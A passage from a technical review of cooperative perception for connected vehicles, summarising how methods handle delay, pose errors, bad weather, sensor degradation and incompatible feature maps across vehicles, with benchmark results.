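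The extra steps add little computing time because they work on a short list of boxes. CoAnchor took 49.39 ms per frame without feedback, 51.62 ms with one round and 52.51 ms with two. V2X-ViT took 110.62 ms and TraF-Align 121.73 ms, both longer than the 100 ms between frames.

The result doesn't depend on very precise settings. Varying one parameter at a time on V2V4Real changed AP@0.5 by less than 0.003, except that tightening the initial distance limit to 2 m lowered it by 0.006. However, Li and colleagues set the uncertainty parameters using V2V4Real training data with the same error levels, 200 ms and (0.6 m, 0.6°), as their main comparison.

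To test the constant-velocity assumption, they selected the 19% of V2V4Real frames in which at least one object turned sharply or departed from a constant-velocity path by more than 0.5 m. CoAnchor's AP@0.5 fell from 0.670 over all frames to 0.628 on these frames, while the combination's fell from 0.610 to 0.588. CoAnchor still scored higher, but its drop was about twice as large. Most objects in these frames may have kept a roughly constant velocity, so the loss for the manoeuvring vehicles could be larger.

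### Networks that learn both corrections

*CoST* and *V2X-ViT* rely on the fusion network to account for how objects have shifted. *CoST* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats an old map as if it came from another vehicle with a known delay. The network keeps one past fused map, warps it to the present and combines it with the current maps. For each location, it learns where to sample in every map and how much weight to give each sample, so it can in principle collect a car's features from a displaced position.

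Tang and colleagues found CoST robust to delay on V2V4Real and to pose noise on V2XSet, but they didn't test the two together. In the joint tests on OPV2V, a 200 ms delay and pose noise of (0.6 m, 0.6°) reduced CoST's AP@0.5 from 0.972 to 0.479, far below the ego-only baseline. V2X-ViT's fell only to 0.759. The comparison somewhat favours V2X-ViT, which was trained with pose noise of (0.2 m, 0.2°) and delays of 200 to 300 ms. CoST's drop was also less than half as large on V2V4Real, whose training recordings already contain some errors.

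A network can also learn the corrections in separate stages. In *Sparse2comm*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) first rebuild missing parts of the map, then correct the motion and finally the remaining position error. To train the position stage, they shift a map by a known amount and have the network undo the shift. Like CoRA, this stage predicts a separate offset for each cell.

Their mixed test combines a 200 ms delay, position noise of 0.5 m, heading noise of 3° and the random loss of up to 90% of the transmitted features. On DAIR-V2X, CoAlign's AP@0.5 fell from 0.687 to 0.408 and V2X-ViT's from 0.584 to 0.373, both below the 0.425 achieved by the ego vehicle alone. Sparse2comm's AP@0.5 fell from 0.694 to 0.581.

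The ablation gives some reason to doubt that the two corrections always need a feedback loop. Under the mixed errors, adding only the motion stage to the basic network raised AP@0.5 by 0.037, and adding only the position stage raised it by 0.106. Adding both raised it by 0.138, close to the sum of the separate gains. Yang and colleagues also raised the basic network's score from 0.380 to 0.455 without adding any of the stages, by training it on shifted and incomplete maps.

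*Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It keeps the warped old map and lets a network add only limited corrections, mainly near detected objects. In its tests, tracks built from detected boxes were often too noisy to guide the movement of features. CoAnchor moves features this way and may have the same problem, although its own results show that the method can work.

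### Position errors that persist

CoAnchor's tests draw pose errors from a normal distribution, but Sun and colleagues found that most of the error in V2X-Seq was a shift shared by all objects in a message. Because this shift changed slowly from one message to the next, they track it with a Kalman filter instead of estimating it afresh for each message.

CoMET works with boxes. It predicts the received objects' current positions, matches them with the ego vehicle's detections and averages the differences to get $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$. It then updates the estimated shift $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$:

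$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \leftarrow \hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}} + k\,(\bar{\mathbf{z}} - \hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}), \qquad k = \frac{p}{p + r^2/n}.$$

Here $p$ is the variance of the current estimate, $n$ the number of matched objects and $r$ the typical error of one match, set to 0.6 m. More matches increase $k$, which gives the new message more influence. Without any matches, the estimate stays the same and its uncertainty grows. This applies to the 38% of messages that had no object in common with the ego vehicle's detections. CoAnchor requires at least three matched trajectories, which would probably rule out a correction for all of those messages and some others.

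Averaged over delays from 0 to 400 ms, the ego vehicle alone scored 0.622 AP@0.7. Late fusion with the poses available while driving scored 0.632, and CoMET raised this to 0.666. When Sun and colleagues used the position corrections supplied with the dataset, which a vehicle on the road wouldn't have, the score was 0.695. An extra 400 ms of delay lowered CoMET's score by only 0.017, so position errors reduced accuracy more than delay did in these recordings.

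Tracking the shift over time brought only part of the gain, since averaging the matches in the current message alone gave 0.661. The benefit also depends on the kind of error. In simulation with no delay, CoMET gained 0.089 AP@0.7 when the error resembled the one in V2X-Seq, but only 0.006 when the noise was independent in every frame. CoMET can't correct a heading error, and it can't find an initial shift larger than 2.5 m because it doesn't match boxes farther apart than that.

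Sun and colleagues also found a problem with the labels in V2X-Seq. The dataset's position correction is exactly zero for 28% of the validation messages, almost always because there was no shared object to calculate it from. In 45% of the remaining messages, the correction is at the limit of the range that the dataset's makers apparently searched. The official positions of objects seen only by the roadside unit include these faulty corrections, so a method can lose points for placing such an object correctly. With two alternative sets of labels, CoMET's advantage over uncorrected late fusion grew from 0.035 to about 0.04.

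## Errors from distance, occlusion and bad weather

Even when a collaborator's feature map arrives without delay and is exactly aligned, it can cause errors in the ego vehicle's perception, because the sensor data behind it may be sparse, incomplete or false.

### Fewer points with distance

A lidar sends out its pulses at fixed angles, so the pulses spread apart as they travel. A surface of width $w$ and height $h$ that faces the sensor at range $r$ returns about

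$$N = \frac{w\,h}{r^2\,\Delta\varphi\,\Delta\theta}$$

points, where $\Delta\varphi$ and $\Delta\theta$ are the horizontal and vertical angles between pulses, in radians. For the rear of a car, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, and steps of 0.2° and 0.35°, this gives about 320 points at 20 m and 20 at 80 m. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 1.7 m tall returns about 70 points at 26 m, the distance of the oncoming car in the earlier example, and 7 or 8 at 80 m.

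These are upper limits because the echo also weakens with the square of the range. The surface scatters the light in many directions, and the receiver catches a smaller share of it at longer range. A dark, distant car may return fewer points than the formula gives, or none.

The remaining points are farther apart. At 80 m, neighbouring pulses are 0.28 m apart sideways, so the outermost point can lie almost that far inside the car's real edge. A slightly larger sideways shift, 0.32 m, is enough to lower a car's IoU to 0.7.

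Little of this is explicit in the feature map. The car's rear covers four or five cells, with about 70 points per cell at 20 m and about 4 at 80 m. In both cases, PointPillars encodes each cell's points as 64 values, none of which is a count. The largest value among four points is less reliable than the largest among 70, but the fusion network has to infer that from the values themselves.

### Empty cells and unseen cells

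A pulse that hits a truck shows that the truck is there and that the path to it is clear, but gives no information about the space behind the truck. A grid cell can therefore be occupied, observed to be empty, or never observed.

PointPillars uses only the lidar returns and ignores the paths of the pulses. Cells without points start as zeros, whether they are on an open road or behind a truck. Close to the vehicle, returns from the road surface partly make up for this, since a cell with ground points must have been in view. But for a lidar 1.9 m above the road, the rings of ground points are about 0.3 m apart at a range of 10 m and 5 m apart at 40 m. At 40 m, most cells on a clear road therefore contain no points, just like those behind the truck. Later layers can learn that large objects cast shadows, but this is an uncertain inference from the pattern of points.

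When two maps disagree, the ego vehicle's zeros behind the truck are not evidence against the pedestrian in the collaborator's map, because the truck blocks the ego vehicle's view. Its zeros on an open stretch of road, however, may be good evidence against a false detection. Averaging the two maps would weaken the pedestrian's signal, while taking the larger value would keep the false detection.

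Software could trace every pulse through the grid and add a channel that marks observed free space. This takes extra computing and makes the message larger, and a missing return is ambiguous because a wet or dark surface can also fail to return a pulse. Some methods use a simpler mask. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, mark the cells near a sensor's returns, but this still doesn't separate observed free space from space the sensor didn't observe. Object messages handle this better, because the European format has a container for the regions that the sender's sensors cover.

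Raising a sensor shortens the stretch of road hidden behind an obstacle. A truck 3 m high hides all of the road directly behind it from a sensor on a car's roof. From a sensor 7.5 m up a light pole and 20 m away, the same truck hides only about 13 m of road. For *CoInfra*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) mounted 14 roadside units at this height in Waterloo, Canada, and studied conflicts between road users at a roundabout. In the hardest cases, a vehicle's awareness of the safety-critical road users at the decisive moments was 33% to 46% complete with its own sensors and 86% to 100% complete with the roadside units added.

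### Fog, rain and snow in lidar data

Water droplets scatter and absorb laser light on the way out and again on the way back. The strength of an echo is roughly

$$P \propto \frac{1}{r^2}\, e^{-2\alpha r},$$

where $\alpha$ describes the density of the fog. If visibility is 100 m, $\alpha$ is about 0.03 per metre. The fog then removes 70% of the echo from an object at 20 m, 95% at 50 m and more than 99% at 80 m. An object 80 m from the ego vehicle may therefore be undetectable, while a collaborator 20 m from it still gets a usable echo. Cooperation can help in fog even though both vehicles are in it.

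The droplets also reflect some light back to the sensor. If a lidar records only the strongest echo of each pulse, and nearby fog returns more light than a distant car, it records a false point in the fog instead of a real one on the car. Snowflakes are large enough to block part of a beam and produce separate false points. False points around a collaborator can be especially troublesome because warping may move them to a part of the street where the ego vehicle has few points of its own.

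But adding up lost and false points doesn't fully explain the missed detections. Ma and colleagues used V2X-R, a simulated dataset with the same scenes in clear weather, fog and snow. In the clear scans, they replaced either the points on vehicles or the points around them with those from the bad-weather version. V2X-ViT had correctly detected 22,642 vehicles in clear weather, counting each vehicle again at each moment. The table shows how many of these it missed after the replacements.

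| Simulated weather | Only points on vehicles changed | Only surroundings changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 9,703 | 5,774 | 14,717 |
| Snow | 4,739 | 10,092 | 14,889 |

In snow, changes to the points around vehicles did more damage than changes to the points on them. Convolutions make each number in a feature map depend on a wide area around it, so adding or removing points beside a car can change the features at the car. When Ma and colleagues restored the clear-weather features around the objects just before fusion, V2X-ViT recovered 97% of the vehicles lost to changed surroundings in fog and 99% in snow. Restoring equally large areas elsewhere recovered less than 0.5%.

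### Blur and darkness in camera images

A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so a network has to estimate how far away each part of the image is before it can place the features on the ground grid. If the image is blurred or dark, the network may not recognise a car, or it may place the car's features at the wrong distance. This distance error looks much like a pose error, except that it can differ from one object to the next.

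Motion blur increases with exposure time. During a 20 ms exposure, a car crossing the view at 10 m/s moves 0.2 m. In the dark, the camera collects less light, so random noise makes up a larger share of the signal. A longer exposure collects more light but increases the blur. Fog reduces image contrast, but it weakens lidar echoes more because lidar light crosses the fog twice, while light from the scene crosses it once to reach the camera. With 100 m visibility, an object 50 m away keeps about 22% of its contrast, compared with 5% of its lidar echo.

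### Bad images from a collaborator

Du, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RCP-Bench*, tested ten cooperative models with 14 kinds of camera corruption: brightness, darkness, fog, frost, snow, reduced colour, a failed camera, three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, and images taken at the wrong time. They applied these to OPV2V, V2XSet and DAIR-V2X to create OPV2V-C, V2XSet-C and DAIR-V2X-C. Some tests corrupt only the ego vehicle's images, some only the collaborators', and the rest both. The last group includes tests that give the ego vehicle and the collaborators different faults, add a timing error to another fault, or use unfamiliar streets.

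When fog affected every camera, the cooperative methods listed for OPV2V-C lost 67% to 81% of their AP@0.5. They lost 17% to 28% when images came from the wrong moment.

The tests with different faults show how much harm a bad collaborator can do. The ego-only baseline with a clean camera is 0.357 AP@0.5, and the supplement to *RCP-Bench* gives these scores:

| Method | All cameras clean | Collaborators dark | Ego vehicle dark |
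|---|---|---|---|
| CoBEVT | 0.405 | 0.254 | 0.150 |
| F-Cooper | 0.349 | 0.214 | 0.218 |
| V2VNet | 0.466 | 0.181 | 0.064 |
| DiscoNet | 0.473 | 0.295 | 0.187 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.586 | 0.330 | 0.148 |
| Late fusion | 0.684 | 0.357 | 0.508 |

CoBEVT, a transformer that fuses BEV maps, scored 0.048 above the ego-only baseline when the collaborators' images were clean and 0.103 below it when they were dark. All the feature-fusion methods fell below the baseline when the collaborators' images were dark, even though the ego vehicle's own images were perfect.

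Late fusion was almost exactly at the baseline, probably because a detector finds almost nothing in a dark image and so sends almost no boxes, which does no harm. A feature map from a dark image still has numbers in its cells, and the fusion network may treat them as evidence. Late fusion also did best with a dark ego camera, since it passes on the collaborators' boxes unchanged.

The benchmark measures the harm from bad collaborators with an index,

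$$\text{NegC} = 100 \cdot \frac{1 - \text{AP}_{\text{bad collaborators}}}{1 - \text{AP}_{\text{ego-only}}},$$

which is above 100 when cooperation is worse than driving alone. For CoBEVT with dark collaborators it is 116. The harm isn't universal, though. On V2XSet-C, V2X-ViT averaged 89 across the corruptions at a looser IoU threshold of 0.3, so on average it still benefited from its collaborators.

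### Training for bad images

Du and colleagues propose two remedies, both applied during training. RCP-Drop randomly discards features from collaborators, with a varying rather than fixed probability, so that the network learns to work without them.

RCP-Mix changes the features' overall statistics. It builds on MixStyle, an earlier method that takes features $F_a$ with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$ and blends these two values with those of a second set, $b$:

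$$F_a' = \big(\lambda\sigma_a + (1-\lambda)\sigma_b\big)\,\frac{F_a - \mu_a}{\sigma_a} + \lambda\mu_a + (1-\lambda)\mu_b.$$

RCP-Mix mixes the level and spread of features between vehicles in the same scene, using a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This changes the features much as different lighting might, but preserves their pattern.

The published scores are for both remedies used together with batch-normalisation (BN) adaptation, a known technique that recalculates the network's normalisation from the images it is processing. The corrupted score is the average AP@0.5 over all 14 corruptions when they affect every vehicle. NegC is the average over ten corruptions that affect the collaborators.

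| Model and training | Clean AP@0.5 | Corrupted AP@0.5 | NegC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBEVT | 0.405 | 0.159 | 111.5 |
| with BN adaptation | 0.427 | 0.279 | 112.9 |
| with BN adaptation and RCP-Mix | 0.483 | 0.318 | 109.1 |
| with BN adaptation and RCP-Drop | 0.478 | 0.307 | 109.5 |
| AttFuse | 0.371 | 0.160 | 121.6 |
| with BN adaptation | 0.361 | 0.224 | 126.0 |
| with BN adaptation and RCP-Mix | 0.431 | 0.289 | 115.0 |
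| with BN adaptation and RCP-Drop | 0.452 | 0.276 | 115.6 |

Both remedies help when all the images are bad, and they also improve scores on clean images. For CoBEVT, however, the adaptation alone produced three quarters of the gain on corrupted images. Collaborators with bad images also remained harmful on average. When the collaborators' images were dark, RCP-Mix lowered CoBEVT's NegC from 116.0 to 114.5, while RCP-Drop raised it to 119.4.

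*RCDN* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs a failed or blurred camera view from the other vehicles' cameras. It models the static background and the moving objects separately, then renders what the failed camera should have recorded. This requires another working camera with a view of the same place, so it suits a broken or dirty camera better than fog that affects all the cameras.

### Training lidar networks on clean data only

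In *DSRC*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated six lidar corruptions: fog, snow, missing beams, motion blur, crosstalk between lidars, and a switch to a lidar with fewer beams. They describe their benchmark as the first to cover such a range, though others had already studied cooperative perception in bad weather. They simulated missing beams by deleting 16 at random, and motion blur by shifting every point by random noise.

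DSRC trains a student network to match a teacher network. The teacher's input contains dense objects assembled from all the vehicles' points, with every object point labelled as part of an object. The student gets the ordinary sparse scans and learns to match the teacher's features before and after fusion, as well as its final detections. It also learns to reconstruct the complete point cloud from the fused features. Training uses no corrupted data. Only the student is kept after training, so the method adds no computing time on the road.

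The table gives a selection of the results as AP@0.5 / AP@0.7.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | Ego-only | 0.789 / 0.651 | 0.599 / 0.494 | 0.576 / 0.455 |
| | Late fusion | 0.875 / 0.804 | 0.829 / 0.695 | 0.696 / 0.589 |
| | F-Cooper | 0.874 / 0.794 | 0.638 / 0.535 | 0.596 / 0.532 |
| | V2VNet | 0.923 / 0.832 | 0.682 / 0.571 | 0.739 / 0.669 |
| | DSRC | 0.926 / 0.885 | 0.835 / 0.698 | 0.741 / 0.673 |
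| DAIR-V2X | Ego-only | 0.542 / 0.424 | 0.262 / 0.198 | 0.358 / 0.268 |
| | Late fusion | 0.563 / 0.435 | 0.371 / 0.251 | 0.450 / 0.280 |
| | F-Cooper | 0.582 / 0.417 | 0.270 / 0.186 | 0.209 / 0.117 |
| | V2VNet | 0.619 / 0.446 | 0.367 / 0.258 | 0.483 / 0.324 |
| | DSRC | 0.695 / 0.565 | 0.428 / 0.337 | 0.454 / 0.335 |

In simulated snow on DAIR-V2X, F-Cooper performed far below the ego-only baseline. A plausible cause is that F-Cooper keeps the larger value when it fuses features, so a strong false feature from either side is always kept. Zhang and colleagues also attribute F-Cooper's poor robustness to this simple rule.

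The DSRC paper states that its method outperforms other cooperative methods under every corruption, but V2VNet scored higher in snow on DAIR-V2X at AP@0.5. In fog on OPV2V, plain late fusion came within 0.006 of DSRC at both thresholds.

Part of DSRC's advantage comes from its training method rather than cooperation. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ego-only detector with the same method, its AP@0.5 in fog on DAIR-V2X rose from 0.262 to 0.363. The cooperative detector scored 0.065 higher than this ego-only detector and 0.166 higher than the original one.

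In *Diff-KD*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and try to repair the features before fusion. They use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. During training, it learns to recover the teacher network's features from noise, guided by one vehicle's own features. On the road, it starts from pure noise and produces a cleaned-up version of each vehicle's map in ten steps. A fusion stage then weights the maps cell by cell, partly to suppress plausible features that the diffusion model may have added without any evidence in the scan.

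Diff-KD scored 0.813 AP@0.7 under crosstalk on OPV2V, compared with 0.703 for DSRC. In fog the two were nearly level at 0.710 AP@0.5, and late fusion scored 0.703. The test's seven corruptions don't include snow. On clean data from DAIR-V2X, the fusion stage alone raised AP@0.5 from 0.738 to 0.782, and adding the teacher-based training with its feature repair raised it only to 0.783. Lyu and colleagues don't report this comparison for fog, so it is hard to tell how much the repair itself helps in bad weather.

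### Adding radar

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely affects it. A 4D radar measures range, horizontal direction, height and the speed at which an object approaches or recedes, but it returns far fewer points than a lidar.

V2X-R (2025) is a cooperative dataset that combines simulated lidar and radar data. The method published with it uses radar features to guide a diffusion model that cleans up the lidar features. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that combines lidar and radar points in one map and gives more weight to cells where the radar measures movement.

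To do this they first remove the vehicle's own motion from the measured speed:

$$v_r = v_{\text{rel}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{ego}} \cdot \mathbf{u},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the measured speed, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{ego}}$ the vehicle's velocity and $\mathbf{u}$ the direction to the object. They also add radar points from earlier frames, moving each one by $v_r\,\Delta t$ along that direction. Only motion towards or away from the sensor counts, so a car crossing at a right angle appears stationary.

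They trained their models in clear weather and tested them in simulated bad weather. These are AP@0.5 scores in light traffic, all for the same cooperative method, Where2comm:

| Weather | Lidar | Lidar and radar | Lidar, radar and motion weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.748 |
| Heavy rain | 0.635 | 0.722 | 0.752 |
| Fog | 0.360 | 0.631 | 0.649 |

Radar restored most of the detection performance lost in fog. On the full test set, the approach reached 0.647 AP@0.5 and took 58 ms, compared with 0.556 and 108 ms for the retrained V2X-R method.

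The main weakness of the test is that the simulation degrades the cameras and the lidar but leaves the radar perfect. Yazgan and colleagues justify this by citing studies that found fog and rain have negligible effects on radar, and by noting that no validated model of these effects exists. The simulation also omits false radar echoes from reflections. In real fog recordings from single trucks, simply adding radar to lidar lowered AP@0.5 from 0.258 to 0.245, while their complete method raised it to 0.338, so the benefit of real radar data evidently depends on how well the network handles them.

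### Recordings from real bad weather

Real cooperative recordings from bad weather are scarce. In the comparison of datasets by Ning and colleagues, all the real datasets with more than one vehicle come from clear weather. DAIR-V2X includes rain, and V2X-Radar, which pairs a vehicle with a roadside unit, includes rain and snow. CoInfra includes heavy snow and freezing rain, but only in recordings from its roadside units. Its smaller part with a vehicle comes from clear weather.

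Ma and colleagues tested cooperation between pairs of these units in rain, snow and freezing rain. A single unit scored 0.081 AP@0.7 for cars. Late fusion raised this to 0.147 and V2X-ViT to 0.257, which is still low. In a rainy recording from the DAIR-V2X family, by contrast, F-Cooper scored 0.329, below the 0.450 of the receiver alone. F-Cooper scored even lower in a dry recording, at 0.235, so rain can't be the only cause of its poor result.

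Removing snowflakes from the scans before detection can make detection worse. Two standard filters lowered V2X-ViT's score on the CoInfra recordings from 0.257, one to 0.221 and the other to 0.098. Such filters remove isolated points, and the few points on a distant car are isolated too. A lidar version of RCP-Mix raised the score to 0.276.

In 117 of the 432 cases where V2X-ViT missed a car, it had produced an accurate box but discarded it, nearly always because the box's confidence was too low. Ma and colleagues' repair method re-scores the boxes using both units' lidar points and tries small corrections to their position and size. It raised the score to 0.299, mostly through the re-scoring, but doubled the processing time to 0.58 s, the length of nearly six frames.

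### How far to trust simulated weather

Simulation is useful because it can apply different weather to exactly the same scene. The experiment that separated points on vehicles from points around them depended on such matched scenes. Real recordings rarely provide them. In the truck recordings, the lidar-only detector scored higher in fog than in clear weather because all the foggy scenes were on motorways, where there were fewer vehicles and fewer blocked views.

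The size of a simulated loss is much less certain. In fog on OPV2V, DSRC scored 0.835 AP@0.5 in its own paper and 0.710 in the Diff-KD paper, although its clean scores in the two papers differed by no more than 0.01. Differences in the fog simulation could well explain this. A result such as "a loss of 20 points in fog" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the density of the fog and how the simulation models it.

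Simulations also differ in which physical effects they include. The fog and snow models in the DSRC tests calculate how particles weaken, block and reflect each beam. This is much more realistic than deleting random points, but it omits some road conditions, such as spray from other vehicles or ice on the sensor's window.

Bad weather can remove points from a scan in a pattern that random deletion does not reproduce. Ma and colleagues compared roadside scans from clear weather and freezing rain and identified directions in which the bad-weather scans consistently had far fewer points. They then deleted the points in those directions from other scans, but kept all points on labelled objects. V2X-ViT lost 72 of 326 correct detections, compared with 10 to 18 when they deleted the same number of points at random. In 47 of the 72 cases, the receiving unit alone had missed the vehicle even before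 the deletion, so detecting it had depended on cooperation.

This result did not hold everywhere. In three other real recordings, F-Cooper lost 23, 252 and 12 detections with the directional deletion and 36, 40 and 7 with the random one. When Ma and colleagues transferred the freezing-rain pattern to simulated scans from V2X-R, V2X-ViT lost only 8 of 216 detections (4%). The same pattern of missing points removed 22% of detections in the real scans, which suggests that the simulated scenes were easier to begin with.

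## Vehicles with different sensors and different networks

A collaborator's feature map can be useless to the ego vehicle if a different network computed it, even in clear weather with exact poses and no delay.

### Why aligned maps can still be incompatible

Training doesn't give the channels of a feature map fixed meanings. Suppose channel 5 is high at the edges of objects in the ego vehicle's network, but high on empty road in the collaborator's. At the edge of a parked car, the ego vehicle's map has 0.9 in this channel and the collaborator's has 0.1. On the open road next to the car, the values are 0.1 and 0.9. Taking the larger value gives 0.9 in both cells, and averaging gives 0.5 in both, so channel 5 no longer distinguishes the car from the road.

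Both networks can still be excellent detectors on their own. Let $\mathbf{f}$ be the numbers in one cell, $W$ the weights of the next layer and $P$ a matrix that puts the channels in a different order. Then

$$(W P^T)(P\,\mathbf{f}) = W\,\mathbf{f}.$$

Reordering a layer's channels does not change the network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match, so training does not favor any one order. For 64 channels there are about $10^{89}$ possible orders. Real networks also divide information among their channels differently, so reordering the channels would not be enough to match them.

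Song, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *HyDRA*, measured the mismatch by running a collaborator's feature map through the ego vehicle's fusion module and detection head, then scoring the resulting boxes from 0 to 1 against the collaborator's own. A PointPillars network trained jointly with the ego vehicle's network averaged about 0.51. One with the same design, trained separately on the same dataset, averaged at most 0.01, no better than networks with a different design. The separately trained network had also learned to detect alone instead of cooperatively, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from that and how much from the new training run.

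Using such maps without conversion can greatly reduce accuracy, though the loss depends heavily on the receiving network. In *STAMP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined unconverted maps from four different networks. The mean IoU of one network, which marks the cells that contain moving objects, fell from 0.675 to 0.070. The AP@0.5 of a lidar detector in the same group fell only from 0.941 to 0.909.

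The grids can differ too. That lidar detector used 64 by 64 cells with 256 channels, while the other three networks used 128 by 128 cells with 64 channels. Interpolation can match the grids, but it can't add detail that a coarse grid lacks.

Differences in sensor height can cause a mismatch even between identical networks. PointPillars takes each point's height as an input. Relative to the sensor, the road is at −1.9 m for a lidar on a car and −7.5 m for one on a pole. Software that keeps only points between −3 m and 1 m, a range used in the HyDRA tests on OPV2V, will discard every car in the pole's data unless it converts the heights first. Even after conversion, the scans differ because the pole's lidar scans mostly roofs and the car's lidar scans mostly sides and rears.

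A lidar with more laser beams puts more rows of points on an object. In DAIR-V2X, the roadside lidar has 300 beams and the vehicle's has 40. *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested a single simulated car with different lidars. The car's AP@0.7 was 0.606 with 64 beams, 0.504 with 32 and 0.281 with 16.

### Fitting new vehicles to a common feature space

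HEAL, a framework proposed by Lu and colleagues, starts with one type of vehicle and trains its encoder, fusion module and detection head together. This training determines what each feature channel represents. The fusion module works at three resolutions and gives more weight to cells that probably contain an object.

To add a new type of vehicle, the manufacturer trains only a new encoder $f_\phi$:

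$$\min_{\phi}\; L\Big(f^*_{\text{head}}\big(f^*_{\text{fusion}}(f_\phi(\mathbf{O}))\big),\, \mathbf{Y}\Big).$$

$\mathbf{O}$ is the new vehicle's sensor data, $\mathbf{Y}$ the true boxes and $L$ the detection error. Asterisks mark the frozen parts. If the frozen parts treat a high value in channel 5 as an edge, the new encoder has to put edges in channel 5 for the model to predict the boxes correctly.

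The newcomer needs a copy of the fusion module and the head, but it doesn't have to reveal its own encoder or recordings. It can train on data from single vehicles, which are much easier to collect than synchronised recordings from several.

Lu and colleagues started with a 64-beam lidar car and added a camera car, a 32-beam lidar car with a different network, and a second camera car. With their method, HEAL, AP@0.7 rose from 0.606 to 0.726, then 0.812, then 0.813. Late fusion ended at 0.685. F-Cooper ended at 0.494, worse than the first car alone, even though it was retrained for every new combination. HM-ViT, a transformer built for mixed sensors, also needed complete retraining each time and reached 0.755. Adding the last camera car required training 83 million parameters for HM-ViT and 7 million for HEAL.

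HEAL's advantage was less consistent on the real recordings of DAIR-V2X. With a second lidar network it scored 0.770 AP@0.5 against 0.709 for V2X-ViT, but with one of the camera networks it scored 0.658 against 0.654.

A manufacturer with a well-tested encoder may not want to change it. It could install a second one just for cooperation, but the car would then have to run both. *Faster-HEAL* (2026) keeps the existing encoder unchanged and trains a small module that converts its output to the common space. *HeteroPROMPT* (2026) takes a similar approach.

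### Converting to and from a shared format

STAMP leaves each vehicle's whole network unchanged. Gao and colleagues first train a separate "protocol" network, whose feature map serves as the shared format. Each type of vehicle then gets an adapter $\phi$, which converts its own features to this format, and a reverter $\psi$, which converts received features back:

$$\mathbf{F}_{j \to i} = \psi_i\big(\phi_j(\mathbf{F}_j)\big).$$

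With 12 types of vehicle, this takes 24 small converters. Direct translation would take 132, one for each direction between every pair. The converters for a new type add about 1 MB and take 2.36 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 17.07 hours for the existing methods tested.

Each manufacturer needs the protocol network but not the other manufacturers' networks. It also needs recordings of the same scenes from its own sensors and from the type of sensor the protocol network uses. A company whose cars have only cameras would therefore need matching lidar data if the protocol network used lidar.

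*GT-Space* (Wang, Xu and Tan, 2026) defines the shared format from labels instead of from a sensor. A small network turns the true boxes in a scene into a BEV map, and each type of vehicle has one converter, trained to reproduce that map from the vehicle's own features. All the vehicles then use a common fusion network and detection head. The format contains only labelled objects, so it would probably help little in finding lanes or kerbs.

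Wang and colleagues compared these methods on OPV2V with two lidar networks and two camera networks. The table gives AP@0.5 / AP@0.7 for one ego vehicle of each kind.

| Method | Lidar ego vehicle | Camera ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-only | 0.738 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.354 |
| Late fusion | 0.818 / 0.690 | 0.818 / 0.690 |
| HEAL | 0.894 / 0.806 | 0.842 / 0.726 |
| STAMP | 0.883 / 0.815 | 0.840 / 0.718 |
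| GT-Space | 0.892 / 0.814 | 0.867 / 0.758 |

For the lidar vehicle, the three feature methods scored almost the same. GT-Space helped the camera vehicle more. Without GT-Space's converters, the lidar vehicle's AP@0.7 fell to 0.683, slightly below late fusion, even though the fusion network was still trained on features from different sensors.

Converting an inaccurate feature map does not make it accurate. In the STAMP tests, the best lidar detector scored 0.941 AP@0.5 alone and 0.936 with converted features from the other detectors. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to one of these, a weak camera detector. They suggest dividing vehicles into groups and having them cooperate only within their own group.

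A shared format also tends to suit the vehicles that helped define it. In *NegoCollab* (2025), the initial participants derive the format from their own features. The format is then fixed, and vehicles that join later lose more information when they convert their features to it.

### Meeting an unknown vehicle

All these methods require some training before two vehicles meet. *You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* (2025) moves this training to the encounter itself. The collaborator sends its detections along with its feature maps, and the ego vehicle trains a converter until the ego vehicle's network produces the same detections from those maps. According to Song and colleagues, this takes 1.5 to 2.4 seconds per collaborator. Two oncoming cars, each travelling at 15 m/s, get 45 to 72 m closer in that time, so the converter may be ready too late to help.

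HyDRA instead falls back on a collaborator's object list when the feature maps seem incompatible. The ego vehicle calculates the compatibility score described earlier and fuses the collaborator's feature map only if the score is high enough. The check takes 9.4 ms per collaborator and frame. It is unreliable when the vehicles have few objects to compare. With one shared object in a single frame, it rejected compatible collaborators 42% of the time, compared with 2% for ten objects. These mistakes are fairly harmless, since the ego vehicle still gets the object list.

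Song and colleagues tested this on V2X-Real, a set of real recordings from vehicles and roadside units. One collaborator was compatible, and two had separately trained networks of the same design. Fusing all the features gave an AP@0.5 of 0.364, late fusion gave 0.413 and HyDRA gave 0.477. Part of HyDRA's lead over late fusion comes from the compatible collaborator. If every collaborator were incompatible, HyDRA would be a form of late fusion with pose correction. A method that converts features through a shared codebook scored slightly higher, at 0.482, when it used HyDRA's check to decide which features to convert.

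Object lists can also feed into feature fusion. *Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations* (2026) turns received boxes into features using the ego vehicle's map. New types of collaborator need no extra training, but any object they left off their lists is still missing.

### Lidar, cameras and mixed groups

In 2025, Guo and colleagues compared six cooperative systems on OPV2V, with the networks set up in the HEAL framework. In one test all the vehicles had lidar, in another all had cameras, and in the third the group was mixed. The ego vehicle in the mixed group had either sensor, chosen at random. These are AP@0.5 scores:

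| System | Lidar only | Cameras only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
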